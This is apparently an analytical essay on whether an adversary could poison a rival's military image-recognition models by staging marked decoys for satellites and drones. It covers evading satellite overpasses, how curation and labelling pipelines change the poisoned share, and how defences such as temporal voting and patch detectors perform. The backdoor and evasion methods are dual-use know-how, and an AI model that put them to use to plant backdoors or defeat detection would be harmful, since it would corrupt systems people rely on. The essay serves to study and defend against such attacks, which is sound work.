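The US military publishes a catalogue of orbits for tens of thousands of objects, and free software converts its entries into overpass times for any place on Earth. The catalogue leaves out the orbits of classified American satellites. Amateur observers estimate many of these orbits from a few timed sightings, which they can make after dusk because the satellites still reflect sunlight.

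Governments treat some of this information as sensitive. U.S. Strategic Command's *Space Surveillance Operations* (2004), a partly declassified directive, has a chapter on "exclusion list" satellites with a section on security precautions. Censors blacked out some of the directive's headings, including two in the chapter on satellite manoeuvres.

Manoeuvres make predictions outdated. If an operator raises a satellite from 500 to 510 km, each circuit takes about 12 seconds longer. After a day the satellite is about three minutes late, and its track has moved by almost 90 km at the equator. Raising the orbit this much takes a change in speed of about 5 metres per second. Turning the plane of the orbit by 10 degrees would take about 1,300 metres per second, so operators rarely do it.

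A satellite can cover a new war with only a small manoeuvre. In 1982 the Soviet reconnaissance satellite Kosmos-1370 moved into position to view the fighting in Lebanon within two days of the Israeli invasion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Strides in Space*. But manoeuvres use fuel, and the Indian space scientist U. R. Rao told The Week (2018) that spy satellites have short lives because they manoeuvre constantly.

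Tasking is harder to discover than an orbit, because an observer on the ground generally cannot see where a satellite points its camera. Tasking is also becoming less regular. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, reports that AI and other software now let its newer satellites adjust their tasking and coordinate with one another (NRO, 2026). Even with a complete list of orbits, an adversary would not know which sites these satellites will photograph.

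### How India hid its nuclear test preparations in 1998

India's underground nuclear tests of May 1998 are the best-known case of a country hiding activity from satellites. In 1995, American satellites had detected test preparations at the Pokhran site in the Rajasthan desert, and US pressure led India to stop them, according to *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006). Even then the evidence was not obvious, and declassified documents that Burr (2013) published call the satellite photographs "as clear as mud".

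The American ambassador showed Indian officials some of the pictures as part of his protest. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) argues that this taught India which signs American analysts looked for. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a US congressional research report, suggests only that the protest may have given India some insight.

When India resumed preparations in 1998, crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking places by dawn. They hid the shafts under camouflage netting and covered cables with sand and local plants. Visiting scientists wore army fatigues to look like maintenance troops. An Indian account, Aviation & Defence Universe's *SHAKTI 98*, adds that the engineer regiment kept up its normal drills and cricket matches by day for almost two months, and that before daybreak it restored the small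 sand dunes that usually formed overnight.

It is less clear how much India relied on a satellite timetable. Diamond (1998), in *India able to evade satellites*, reports the Indian physicist R. R. Subramanian as saying that hiding the work only required choosing hours when the satellites were not observing the site. Geospatial World gives a similar account, in which American satellites photographed Pokhran only once every 6 to 24 hours and Indian scientists knew their schedule. But Thomson (1998), in *India evaded sypsats?*, written a week after the tests, treats this as one of several competing explanations, including negligence in Washington.

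The methods Clark describes would have worked against ordinary cameras without any knowledge of satellite schedules, because it does not matter when during the day a satellite passes if crews do everything at night and restore the site by dawn. India also seems to have used the weather. According to Diamond, the director of the CIA told lawmakers that India chose a season of frequent sandstorms, which would blind the two American KH-11 photographic satellites.

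The most authoritative public account comes from retired admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review. In a press conference transcript published by the Federation of American Scientists (1998), he credited India with "an effective denial activity" but gave about equal weight to American shortcomings. Only one analyst was regularly assigned to the subject. After the tests, his team had ten analysts spend five days on the existing material, and they could piece together signs that something might have been going on.

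A satellite did record bulldozers near the site on 8 May, but nobody raised the alarm until the early hours of 11 May, the day of the first tests (Rediff). India's concealment was incomplete and succeeded partly because nobody studied the pictures in time.

Clark and Jeremiah disagree about whether India also diverted the satellites. Clark writes that India made preparations for a minor missile test on its east coast look like preparations for a more important test, and that American satellites reportedly concentrated on that site instead of Pokhran. Jeremiah said he "wouldn't give too much credence to that report". He had access to the classified record and Clark relies on press reports from 1998, so the diversion may not have had much effect.

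The case also bears on poisoning because unexamined pictures are kept. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told Diamond that the system acquired much more imagery for its archive than analysts examined immediately. A staged scene can enter such an archive even if no analyst notices it at the time. But the review also shows that analysts who return to old pictures with a specific suspicion can find things that everyone missed.

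### Overpass warnings for military units

The United States has also routinely hidden activity from other countries' satellites. Its Satellite Reconnaissance Advance Notice (SATRAN) programme dates from the Cold War and was still running in 2003.

*Space Event Processing* (2003), a chapter of a US military primer on space, describes how SATRAN worked. US Space Command predicted when foreign intelligence satellites would pass over particular sites and warned the units there in time to cover or conceal equipment, or to stop work until the satellite had gone. A separate naval centre did this for the Navy and Marine Corps, and the White Sands Missile Range calculated overflight times for its own users.

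The primer calls the programme "proven" and "reliable" but gives no figures for how often the warnings prevented a photograph. It shows that ordinary units could use orbital predictions without expertise in orbits. An army that distributes such warnings could use the same predictions to decide when to leave something in view.

### Why poisoning needs less precision than hiding

Concealment fails if a single overpass produces a revealing picture that somebody studies. At the 13.5% chance per overpass assumed above, something left in the open has a 23% chance of not being photographed in ten overpasses, and about a 1% chance in thirty. If a rival launches more satellites, the extra overpasses make hiding harder but poisoning easier, because the adversary wants a staged scene to be photographed and it does not matter which satellite takes the picture.

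However, the adversary also has to hide parts of a poisoning campaign, such as the work of moving decoys. Suppose each decoy arrangement stands for 30 days and moving it takes 8 hours in the open. If overpasses come at random, about 1.1% of the pictures will show the work in progress. A larger satellite fleet doesn't change that share, but it increases the number of such pictures.

| Camera overpasses per day | Pictures of 250 arrangements over 30 days each | Pictures that show the work |
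|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 4,000 | about 45 |
| 15 | about 15,000 | about 170 |

One column matters for the model and the other for a human analyst. The model learns from the whole collection, and pictures of the work make up only 1% of it, so the cue share would barely change even if all of them contradicted the false association. An analyst may need only one picture to become suspicious.

The harm such a picture does to an attack depends on the attack. In the marked-decoy example, the rival's analysts are supposed to recognise the decoys, so a picture of a crew inflating one does no harm and may even help them label it correctly. A picture of a crew painting the same marking on one decoy after another would be more damaging, since an analyst might ask why a decoy needs it. Pictures taken before the decoys are marked would also teach the model to recognise decoys without the marking. If the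 decoys are meant to pass as real, a picture of one half-inflated could lead analysts to relabel every other picture of it.

The adversary also has to keep the marking off its real launchers, or at least out of sight, until the war, and so faces the same problem as India. If satellites pass over at four random times a day, a two-hour outdoor trial has about a 4.5% chance of appearing in a usable picture. Over 20 such trials, the chance that at least one appears is about 60%. A reliable timetable of overpasses could greatly reduce this risk if it included every satellite.

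An adversary could not count its successes from any timetable of satellite overpasses, because it would not know how often the rival takes pictures. If the rival tasks its satellites on 3% of overpasses instead of the assumed 30%, the chance of at least one usable camera picture in ten overpasses falls from 77% to 13%. The adversary could not distinguish these cases from the ground, so it could run a campaign for years and be wrong by a factor of six about how many of its scenes the rival had photographed.

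### How much timetables still matter in 2026

The 1998 methods relied on there being few satellites, and on the important ones needing daylight and clear skies. The leading space powers now have many satellites and can take images at night and through cloud.

| Fleet | Satellites | Published revisit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vantor, commercial cameras | about 10 | up to 15 times a day |
| ICEYE, commercial and national radar | at least 79 launched | daily or more often |
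| NRO, US government | over 200 launched in the past few years | none |
| China, government and commercial | over 500 able to do reconnaissance in 2025 | none for the fleet as a whole |

ICEYE, a Finnish company, has grown especially fast. It had launched 76 radar satellites by July 2026 (Aviation & Defence Universe, *ICEYE launches four new satellites aboard Transporter-17*, 2026), and three more followed in December (SatNews, *ICEYE Launches Three SAR Satellites Including MDA CHORUS X-Band Spacecraft*, 2026). Some of these belong to individual governments, and some of the older ones may no longer work. The company plans to double its capacity by late 2027 and wants to build two satellites a week (Ruitenberg, *ICEYE to double radar-satellite capacity by late 2027 as demand surges*, 2026). The revisit rate in the table comes from an undated NewSpace Index page, *ICEYE*, that dates from when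 the fleet was smaller.

Radar works in the dark and through cloud and smoke (EU Reporter (2026)), so crews moving decoys no longer get much protection from working at night or during a sandstorm. But radar responds to shape, roughness and material, not colour, so a painted marking that is obvious to a camera may be invisible to it. Radar satellites could therefore record the crews without contributing any pictures that contain the cue.

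The NRO's new fleet consists of many small satellites, which the agency calls a proliferated architecture. *SpaceX Launches US Spy Satellites Amid Growing China Space Threat* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the fleet's 16th launch was on 5 December 2026. According to the NRO, the fleet helps detect moving vehicles on the ground. This could make it harder to move decoys between sites unnoticed.

NRO probably does not watch most places constantly, judging by its own figures, although its director told Defense One (2024) that "you can't hide because you're constantly being looked at". The agency puts the fleet's total for 2025 at more than 400,000 collections, or about 1,100 a day. Spread evenly over 10,000 sites, that would be one collection per site every nine days. The agency does not explain what counts as a collection, and it surely watches some sites far more than others. Its larger satellites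 and those launched since then make additional collections.

The figure for China comes from the US Space Force. China also has camera satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where they stay above the same point on the equator. These satellites have no overpasses to predict, because the same part of the world is always in view. Their pictures are much coarser at that distance, and a single vehicle would cover a few pixels at most.

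Large fleets still leave some gaps. If n overpasses fall at random times in a day, the average gap is 24/n hours, but the longest one is typically much longer:

longest gap ≈ (24/n) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) hours

| Overpasses per day | Average gap | Typical longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 15 | 1.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 40 | 36 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| 200 | 7 minutes | 42 minutes |

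Fifty radar satellites at 500 km could produce about 40 overpasses a day at the equator, if each could reach the 1,040-km band described above by day and by night. Operators usually space their satellites more evenly than chance would, so the longest gap is shorter than the table suggests. An eight-hour decoy move fits into the longest gap with four overpasses a day, but not with 15. With 40, a crew would have to split the work into short stages or do it under a roof. Overpass predictions are still useful for brief tasks, but a single satellite missing from the adversary's list could pass during an apparently safe gap.

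These limits matter less to an adversary whose rival has few satellites of its own. But the rival may buy commercial images, and the adversary would not know which ones it had ordered.

Drones have no orbit or public timetable. An army may hear a drone or detect it on radar, but often too late to clear away a half-finished scene, and it may miss a small or distant drone. A drone can also stay over one place for hours. It could film a crew setting up a decoy and then the finished decoy. The video would then contain both the poisoned examples and evidence of the deception.

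## Which images reach the training set, and with which labels

A satellite photograph of a staged scene is one picture in a very large archive. Before a model can learn from it, someone has to keep, find, choose and label it, and the adversary sees almost none of this process. For a rare weapon, these steps can raise the staged share of the data several hundredfold while leaving fewer staged pictures than most image-poisoning experiments have needed.

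### How selection changes the count and the share

Suppose a staged image gets through a step with probability u, and any other image with probability v. Then

O_after = O_before · u / v

where O is the number of staged images divided by the number of other images. The count of staged images falls to a fraction u of what it was, but their share rises whenever u is larger than v.

In the invented example below, a rival wants to train a detector for a launcher that only the adversary owns. The rival's satellites have taken 1,000 pictures of about 190 arrangements of marked decoys, roughly what ten months of moving 25 decoys produced in the earlier examples.

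| After this step | All images | Staged images | Staged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 5,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.02% |
| Retention in the archive | 4,000,000 | 800 | 0.02% |
| Search for the launcher | 5,000 | 600 | 12% |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 3,000 | 180 | 6% |
| Selection for labelling | 1,000 | 108 | 11% |
| Labelling, which discards unclear images | 900 | 97 | 11% |
| Setting a fifth aside for testing | 720 | 78 | 11% |
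| Counting only labels that serve the attack | 720 | 62 | 9% |

The search raises the share most, because it removes the farmland and forest. It is also the step where the marked-decoy attack could most easily fail. The attack works only if analysts recognise the decoys, but an analyst who recognises a decoy may not record a launcher at that site, and a search for launchers would then miss the picture. Pictures of decoys reach the training set mainly if the decoys stand close to real launchers or if the developers collect lookalikes on purpose, which they have good reason to do when their current model keeps mistaking decoys for launchers. The adversary therefore needs decoys that fool the rival's current model but not the rival's analysts.

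Removing near-duplicates discards a larger share of whichever images are more repetitive, those of decoys or those of real launchers. Hundreds of pictures of one stationary decoy may shrink to one or two. But real launchers that stay parked also produce near-identical pictures, so an adversary that moves its decoys every month could end up with a larger share of the training set after this step.

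Developers set some labelled images aside to test the model. If they choose these images at random, marked decoys end up in both the training set and the test set. The model will tend to label the marked decoys in the test set as decoys, which is correct, so the poison may slightly improve the test score.

### When the model chooses what to label

Labelling is expensive, so developers sometimes let the current model choose which images people should label next. This is called active learning. A common rule picks the images with the highest entropy,

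H(x) = −Σ p_k · log p_k

where p_k is the probability the model gives to class k for image x. Entropy is high when the model is torn between classes, for instance when it gives "launcher" and "truck" 50% each. An odd-looking vehicle with an unfamiliar marking might well be such a case.

In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers can exploit this. They took 10,000 distorted pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and added a faint wave pattern to 0.5% of them, or about 50, leaving the labels correct. The model then picked 1,000 pictures for labelling over ten rounds. In some runs the attackers also tuned their pictures beforehand to make the model as uncertain as possible. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

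| Selection rule | Poisoned images selected, of about 50 | Share of the 1,000 labelled images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Entropy, untuned images | 15 | 1.5% | 30% |
| Entropy, tuned images | 45 | 4.5% | 44% |

Entropy selection took almost four times as many untuned poisoned images as random selection did. But the attackers had started from pictures that were already difficult for the model, which may explain part of the difference. The effect also varied a lot. With another cue, entropy selection took 2% of the untuned poisoned images from a collection of clothing pictures, where random selection took 13%, but it took 85% from a collection of house numbers.

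Tuning the pictures requires access to the victim's model. When Zhi and colleagues tuned them on a different model, the victim selected them about as often as random selection would have. Two models can be equally accurate and still be uncertain about different images.

*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) tested an attacker who could send images to the model, read its answers and submit new images for possible labelling, but could not see inside the model. The backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time, and in one experiment the poisoned images made up less than 0.1% of the training samples. The researchers also ran 1,000 images through Amazon's commercial labelling service. Every poisoned image passed the default selection rule, and 98.1% got the label the attacker wanted. An adversary staging scenes for a foreign military can neither query the model nor submit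 images for labelling.

Once a model has learned a backdoor, selection tends instead to lower the share of poisoned images. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, trained models on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, then selected the images with the least certain predictions. Usually less than 5% of the selected images were poisoned, because the models quickly learned to classify any image with the cue with high confidence. The results varied widely between runs, and some selections still contained many poisoned images. Rules that aim to cover every kind of image in the collection were more likely to select poisoned ones.

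For a staged scene, this suggests that active learning might select the first marked decoys and skip later ones. That limits how much poison the adversary can add, but it may also protect the backdoor. If a real launcher with the marking appeared in the open, a poisoned model would confidently ignore it, so nobody would label the picture that contradicts the false association. The same could happen if developers search their archive with the current detector.

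### What is public about military pipelines

Project Maven began because US aircraft and satellites were collecting more data each day than the Defense Department's whole workforce could analyse in a lifetime, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The project started with video from tactical drones. The Pentagon first aimed to detect up to 38 categories of object, according to a press report quoted by Best Practice AI. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the first model identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy after a week of trials in the Middle East. Objects in such broad categories appear in footage from everywhere, so a single adversary could supply only a small part of the examples.

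US labelling has since grown into a large industry. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US military and intelligence services, announced its biggest labelling contract, Sequoia, worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years (NGA, 2024). Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports that the agency awarded it to the start-up Enabled Intelligence in September 2025. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* says the labels are for satellite and airborne imagery. Even at an assumed ten dollars a label, $708 million would pay for about 70 million labels. Labels on a few hundred staged images would be a tiny share of that total, but those images could still make up most of the examples of one rare launcher. Because one contractor does so much of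 the work, a single instruction about how to label decoys could also affect many models.

*'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) identifies Enabled Intelligence as also being the company behind a training dataset that includes war footage. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that the dataset, which is open to NATO and Ukrainian users, has gained more than 500,000 hours of drone video from Ukraine. At 30 frames a second, that is about 54 billion frames. Nobody labels more than a small fraction of such a collection, so the rule for choosing frames matters far more than the size of the archive.

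The same holds for Avengers Labs, Ukraine's own platform. Its 5 million annotated frames would fill only about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. Most of the frames come from Delta, Ukraine's combat-management system, according to the defence ministry statement in InternetUA's *Міноборони відкрило доступ до 5 млн кадрів із поля бою* (2026). Antoniuk adds that the sensors include infrared cameras, which might not show a painted marking.

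Britain is the first foreign partner to get access to this platform. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British firms can train models on the data, which must stay inside Ukraine's system. Keeping the data there protects it from theft but does not remove poison already in it, so a scene staged for Ukrainian drones could affect British models too. A 2022 article for the U.S. Naval Institute recommends against sharing datasets among projects for this reason, while noting that separate datasets would be expensive. Russia's defence ministry has also built a service that gives drone developers access to combat data, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*.

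The Polish company SATIM makes software that analyses radar images. In September 2026 it was preparing to present a product that lets intelligence services retrain its models on their own radar images without exposing them, according to Intelligence Online's *SATIM autorise les services à entraîner son IA d'imagerie satellitaire SAR* (2026). A service that retrains on a few hundred recent images of one opponent gives that opponent a much larger share of the training data than a worldwide collection would. If SATIM never sees the images, it cannot notice anything wrong with them.

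### Pretraining on images without labels

Many developers now train a model in two stages. The first is self-supervised pretraining, in which the model learns from unlabelled images, for example by being trained to give similar outputs for two crops of the same picture. Developers then train it on a smaller labelled set for a particular task. No labeller looks at the images during pretraining, so no labeller can reject a scene that the adversary has set up.

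In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) showed that poisoning the first stage can be enough to plant a backdoor. They pasted a small patch onto half the training pictures of one category, about 650 images or 0.5% of the training set. These pictures had no labels, and the labelled pictures in the second stage were clean. In one test, the patched category was Rottweilers. When the researchers put the patch on about 5,000 test pictures, a poisoned model trained with the BYOL method misidentified 966 pictures of other things as Rottweilers, compared with 32 for an unpoisoned model. With another method, MoCo v2, the poisoned model made 458 of these errors and the unpoisoned model made 25.

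These success rates, about 20% and 9%, are low, but the conditions are closer to a staged scene than those of most experiments. The patch appeared only with the chosen category, and the attack relied entirely on that correlation. Saha and colleagues think the model can easily match the patch between two crops because it always looks the same. A marking on a vehicle, however, looks different in every picture. Two older pretraining methods resisted the attack but were much less accurate.

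In semi-supervised learning, the model trains on labelled and unlabelled images together and effectively labels the unlabelled ones itself. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, made such models misclassify chosen images by adding crafted examples equal to 0.1% of the dataset. He points out that unlabelled data get less review than labelled data. His attack uses a calculated sequence of images, which nobody could stage outdoors. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) reviews later work and concludes that pretraining on unlabelled data is not inherently safe.

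A Chinese system shows how few staged scenes might get into a broad collection. In December 2026 CNBC reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had bought a satellite from the Chinese company Chang Guang, and that export-controlled Nvidia chips had helped train the satellite's AI to better identify military targets. Political Wire's *Nvidia Chips Trained Satellite Targeting U.S. Bases* (2026) quotes the report, and Arab Times' *Nvidia Chips Used to Train AI for Chinese Satellite Network* (2026) links it to CGEarthEye, a family of models that Chang Guang has described in detail.

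Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *CGEarthEye* how the company chose its pretraining images. They divided the world into one-kilometre squares, grouped them by land cover, elevation and region, and sampled at random within each group. They took one image per quarter of 2023 for each of 2.015 million squares in China, and one image for each of 7.985 million squares elsewhere from that year's mosaic, a patchwork in which each place appears once. They then thinned out repetitive scenes such as deserts. The paper gives the total as 15 million images, although its breakdown adds up to 16 million.

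The sampled squares cover roughly 6% of the land outside China. Suppose another country had set up 250 decoy arrangements that year, each for one month in a different square. About 15 of those squares would be in the sample, and the mosaic would show the right month for about one in twelve of them, so the dataset would contain about one picture of a decoy on average. The exact figure depends on how the company weighted types of land, but it would have to be several hundred times higher to reach the 650 images that Saha and colleagues used. Each pixel also covers 75 centimetres, so a one-metre marking would be little more than a dot.

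Pretraining on random squares teaches a model what the Earth's surface looks like, but to find air-defence radars, a model normally also needs a second stage of training on labelled pictures of them. Yi and colleagues tested their models on public collections, and neither report on the satellite describes any labelled military images. If such images came from a few foreign bases, the armies that own those bases could have arranged much of what the images show.

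### Images from outside the adversary's territory

A rival can also train on images that the adversary had no chance to stage. One public source is xView, a satellite dataset from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's innovation unit. It contains a million objects in 60 classes, according to DSIAC, a US defence information centre. Such data reduce the adversary's share of the training images for common classes, but much less so for a new launcher, which public datasets rarely contain.

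Developers can fill this gap with synthetic images. The National Academies describe a proposal to train models for satellite imagery on a mixture of generated and hand-labelled examples. If engineers model the launcher on reliable blueprints, the adversary has no influence over the generated pictures. But if they unknowingly model it on photographs of a decoy, every generated picture repeats the decoy's flaws, and one successful deception could produce thousands of training examples. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) warns more generally that a model that generates training data can introduce poisoned examples.

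| Route into the model | Adversary's influence through staged scenes | Does a person label the images? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled reconnaissance images | large for weapons that only it owns | usually |
| Pretraining on a worldwide archive | tiny | no |
| Local retraining on recent images | potentially very large | usually |
| Public or purchased datasets | small, unless they cover its bases | before the rival gets them |
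| Synthetic images | none, unless a decoy served as the model | no, software sets the labels |

*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) points out that users who download other people's datasets or pretrained models give attackers more opportunities. Exploiting these opportunities requires tampering with files, which an adversary who can only stage scenes cannot do.

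### What the labeller has to believe

A staged image helps the adversary only if labellers give it the right label, which depends on the adversary's plan. Decoys meant to distort what a detector learns to recognise as a launcher must be labelled by people who believe they are real, while marked decoys require labellers who can tell that they are fake.

If a fraction a of marked decoys gets the label "decoy" or no box, and the rest get the label "launcher", then the cue share is simply a. In the table at the start of this section it was 80%. Careful labelling can push it higher. Suppose three labellers look at each picture independently and the majority decides. If each of them recognises a decoy with probability a, the majority does so with probability

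a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

For a = 80% this is 90%, but for a = 40% it is only 35%. A better labelling process therefore makes the marked-decoy attack stronger if most labellers can recognise the decoys. Real labellers are not fully independent, because they see the same picture and follow the same instructions.

Labellers also make random mistakes. Trajectory Magazine notes that the tedium of labelling leads to errors from fatigue, and DSIAC reports that the developers of xView accepted some noise in their crowd-sourced labels. If 5% of marked decoys get the wrong label by accident, the cue share falls only from 100% to 95%, so random mistakes do little to protect the rival. However, the cue share is zero if the rules tell labellers to box anything shaped like a launcher and leave others to identify decoys.

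The result also depends on whether labelers leave decoys unboxed or give them their own class. A model trained on unboxed decoys learns to ignore them. A model trained with a "decoy" class still draws a box around a marked launcher in wartime but labels it a decoy, so an analyst who reviews the decoys might catch the mistake.

A rival may label an object using evidence from outside the picture, such as intercepted radio traffic, an agent's report or a radar image that shows no metal where there should be an engine. If this evidence exposes decoys that were meant to pass as real, the rival can relabel every picture of them. The pictures then give the rival's model varied examples for learning to recognise decoys, instead of poisoning it.

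With marked decoys, outside information at first helps the attack, because it makes the "decoy" labels more reliable. But it can also weaken the attack if the rival learns which unmarked vehicles are decoys, because the rival can then use them to train the model to recognise fakes by something other than the marking. Good information about real launchers may also let the rival train on pictures of them under nets or in tunnel entrances, where the adversary staged nothing.

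In the few tests described earlier that used correct labels, unedited photographs mostly failed to plant a backdoor. So even 62 images with exactly the labels the adversary wants might not be enough.

### Cut-off dates and retraining

Every training set has a cut-off date, and a scene staged after it has no effect until the rival trains again. How many staged images build up over time depends on how far back the rival's training data goes. In the example above, ten months of staging left 62 useful images, or about 6 a month. If the rival trains only on the last 12 months of images, its training set never contains more than about 72 useful ones, however many years the campaign lasts. If it retrains on its whole archive, it would have about 360 after five years.

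If the rival instead keeps one model and updates it with new pictures, an old backdoor may fade, as it did in language models. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that fine-tuning on trusted clean data also makes backdoors fade in image classifiers, even when the defender does not know how the attack worked.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, propose measuring an attack by time instead of by the number of poisoned examples. Their reasoning is that an attacker may be able to add any number of examples but cannot backdate them. This suits staged scenes well, because the rival's own sensors record when they took each picture. They define two quantities:

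earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1

t_first and t_last are the dates of the earliest and latest poisoned examples, and t_end is the date data collection ends. Earliness is how long before t_end the attack began, and duration is how long it lasted.

Their defence trains a new model each month on recent data only and lets the latest k models vote. If each model uses one month of data, an attack that began τ months before the cut-off can have affected at most τ of them. When all the clean models agree on an answer, the attack cannot change the outcome as long as

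k − τ > τ

With 24 models, this protects against attacks that began up to 11 months earlier, no matter how many poisoned examples they added.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 news headlines from 71 months, which models sorted into 41 categories. For a sizeable share of the headlines, the method guaranteed that an attack could not change the predicted category if it began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. The voting reduced accuracy only slightly.

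These guarantees don't cover a peacetime campaign of several years, but the voting would still make one harder. Each monthly model in the example would be trained on only about 6 useful staged images. To get 75, the low end of most image experiments, into each of 13 monthly models, the adversary would have to stage about twelve times as many scenes a month for over a year.

This defence would reduce accuracy most for rare weapons. In the headline data, accuracy on college news was 42% for models trained on one month and 57% for models trained on twelve. For world news it fell from 59% to 26%, because old examples were misleading. A launcher that satellites photograph ten times a month is more like college news, since its shape changes little and the rival needs every picture. The rival would therefore be tempted to train on its whole archive for such launchers, the class in which the adversary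 controls the largest share of the images.

### What the adversary would need to know

An adversary planning such a campaign would have to guess most of what determines its success.

| What it would need to know | What it can observe |
|---|---|
| How long the rival keeps its pictures, and how it searches them | almost nothing |
| Whether the training set includes decoys, and how labellers mark them | almost nothing, though contract notices reveal large labelling programmes |
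| How the rival removes duplicates and selects images | nothing, unless the developer publishes its method |
| Which type of model it trains, and at what resolution | sometimes the supplier or a published base model |
| How much public or synthetic data it adds | the public datasets themselves, but not which ones it uses |
| When it cuts off the data and retrains | occasional statements that a dataset keeps growing |
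| Whether the false association has taken hold | nothing before the war |

The outcome depends heavily on these unknowns. If the search in the example had found 40 staged pictures instead of 600, and the later steps had kept the same fractions, about four useful ones would have reached the training set instead of 62, even though the adversary had done the same work.

Developers sometimes reveal a lot. Chang Guang published its sampling rules and pixel size, and said it would release its pretrained models. An opponent could test a released base model to see whether it distinguishes vehicles with a marking from those without it. The test would not reveal what the labelled data contain or how a military customer has retrained the model. The U.S. Naval Institute article advises developers not to let an enemy find out how they collect their data.

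The adversary could learn more in wartime by watching which of its vehicles the rival attacks. But by then the adversary would have revealed the marking, and a launcher's survival would be weak evidence that the marking worked, because the rival may have missed the launcher for many other reasons.

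## How the defender's checks change the amount required

Some staged images that reach a training set will not survive the developers' checks. If a check removes a fraction r of them at random and the attack needs K to remain, the adversary has to supply

K / (1 − r)

If a check removes poisoned images at random, catching 40% of them raises the amount required by two thirds, and catching 96% multiplies it by 25. Real checks rarely work at random, though. An analyst who realises what a marking is for can search for it and delete every image that shows it, while a check that cannot detect the marking deletes none of them.

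Cryptographic signatures, a common safeguard, do not stop an adversary from poisoning reconnaissance data with decoys. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, describes signatures attached to data at collection, which expose later tampering. They work only if the source is honest. A photograph of a decoy has a valid signature because the defender's own satellite took it and nobody altered it afterwards.

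### Searching the images for patches

Liezenga and colleagues built AutoDetect to find parts of an image that do not look like ordinary photographs. It relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The network rebuilds familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. The method has five steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on clean images. TNO used COCO, which is not a military collection.
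2. Run it on a small trusted sample from the dataset under suspicion, and measure the error at every pixel. For the military vehicles, the sample was 99 images.
3. Average the errors over small overlapping squares, or slices. These were 25 pixels wide in images 320 pixels wide.
4. Fit a normal distribution to the averages.
5. In each new image, find the slice with the largest error, and flag the image if that error is above a chosen percentile of the distribution. TNO suggests the 95th or higher.

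To test AutoDetect, the researchers blended a colourful 25-pixel patch into a copy of every test image. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a random patched image gets a higher error than a random clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military vehicles, 0.965 on COCO and 0.970 on another public collection, VOC2007. PAD, an earlier method for locating patches, scored 0.902, 0.633 and 0.725 on the same three datasets.

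AutoDetect was 95% accurate on a VOC2007 test set in which half the images were poisoned. In the marked-decoy example, only 200 of the 100,000 training images are poisoned. If AutoDetect misclassified 5% of the poisoned images and 5% of the clean ones, it would flag 190 poisoned images and 4,990 clean ones.

Small patches are a more serious problem. The table gives AUROC scores on COCO.

| Patch width | With 25-pixel slices | With slices as wide as the patch |
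|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.503 | 0.632 |
| 15 pixels | 0.527 | 0.831 |
| 20 pixels | 0.802 | 0.913 |
| 25 pixels | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| 40 pixels | 0.951 | 0.986 |

Attack tests suggest that even the smallest patches can poison a model well enough to matter, although Liezenga and colleagues doubt it. In their own tests, the 10-pixel patch was the most successful size against YOLOv10 at a 30% poisoning rate. Carlini and Terzis also planted a backdoor with a patch only 4 pixels wide.

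In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, a 25-pixel slice is 7.5 metres across, about the size of a whole vehicle. A one-metre marking would fill less than 2% of the slice, and averaging would hide even a large error. Ordinary-looking paint might not cause a large error at all, since AutoDetect did best on a stark checkerboard and worst on a picture of a banana with a white border. TNO did not test the method on physical patches.

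AutoDetect could still increase the amount of data the adversary must control by leading the adversary to use a fainter marking. In Seddik and Seddik's theory, a marking half as strong needs 16 times the share of poisoned data to work equally well in a model that learns its own features.

### Defences tested on real objects

Wenger and colleagues tried four defences on their face-recognition models, with 25% of the training images poisoned and six worn objects as cues.

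| Defence | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | a small change that pushes any image into one class | found the backdoor in 60% of models for stickers, 30% for tape, 10% for sunglasses and none for the tattoos or bandana |
| Activation Clustering | training images that activate different neurons from the rest | found 41–54% of poisoned images |
| Spectral Signatures | statistical outliers in the model's internal activity | found 41–45% of poisoned images |
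| STRIP | new images whose predicted class stays the same when blended with clean ones | found 11–41% of images with the cue |

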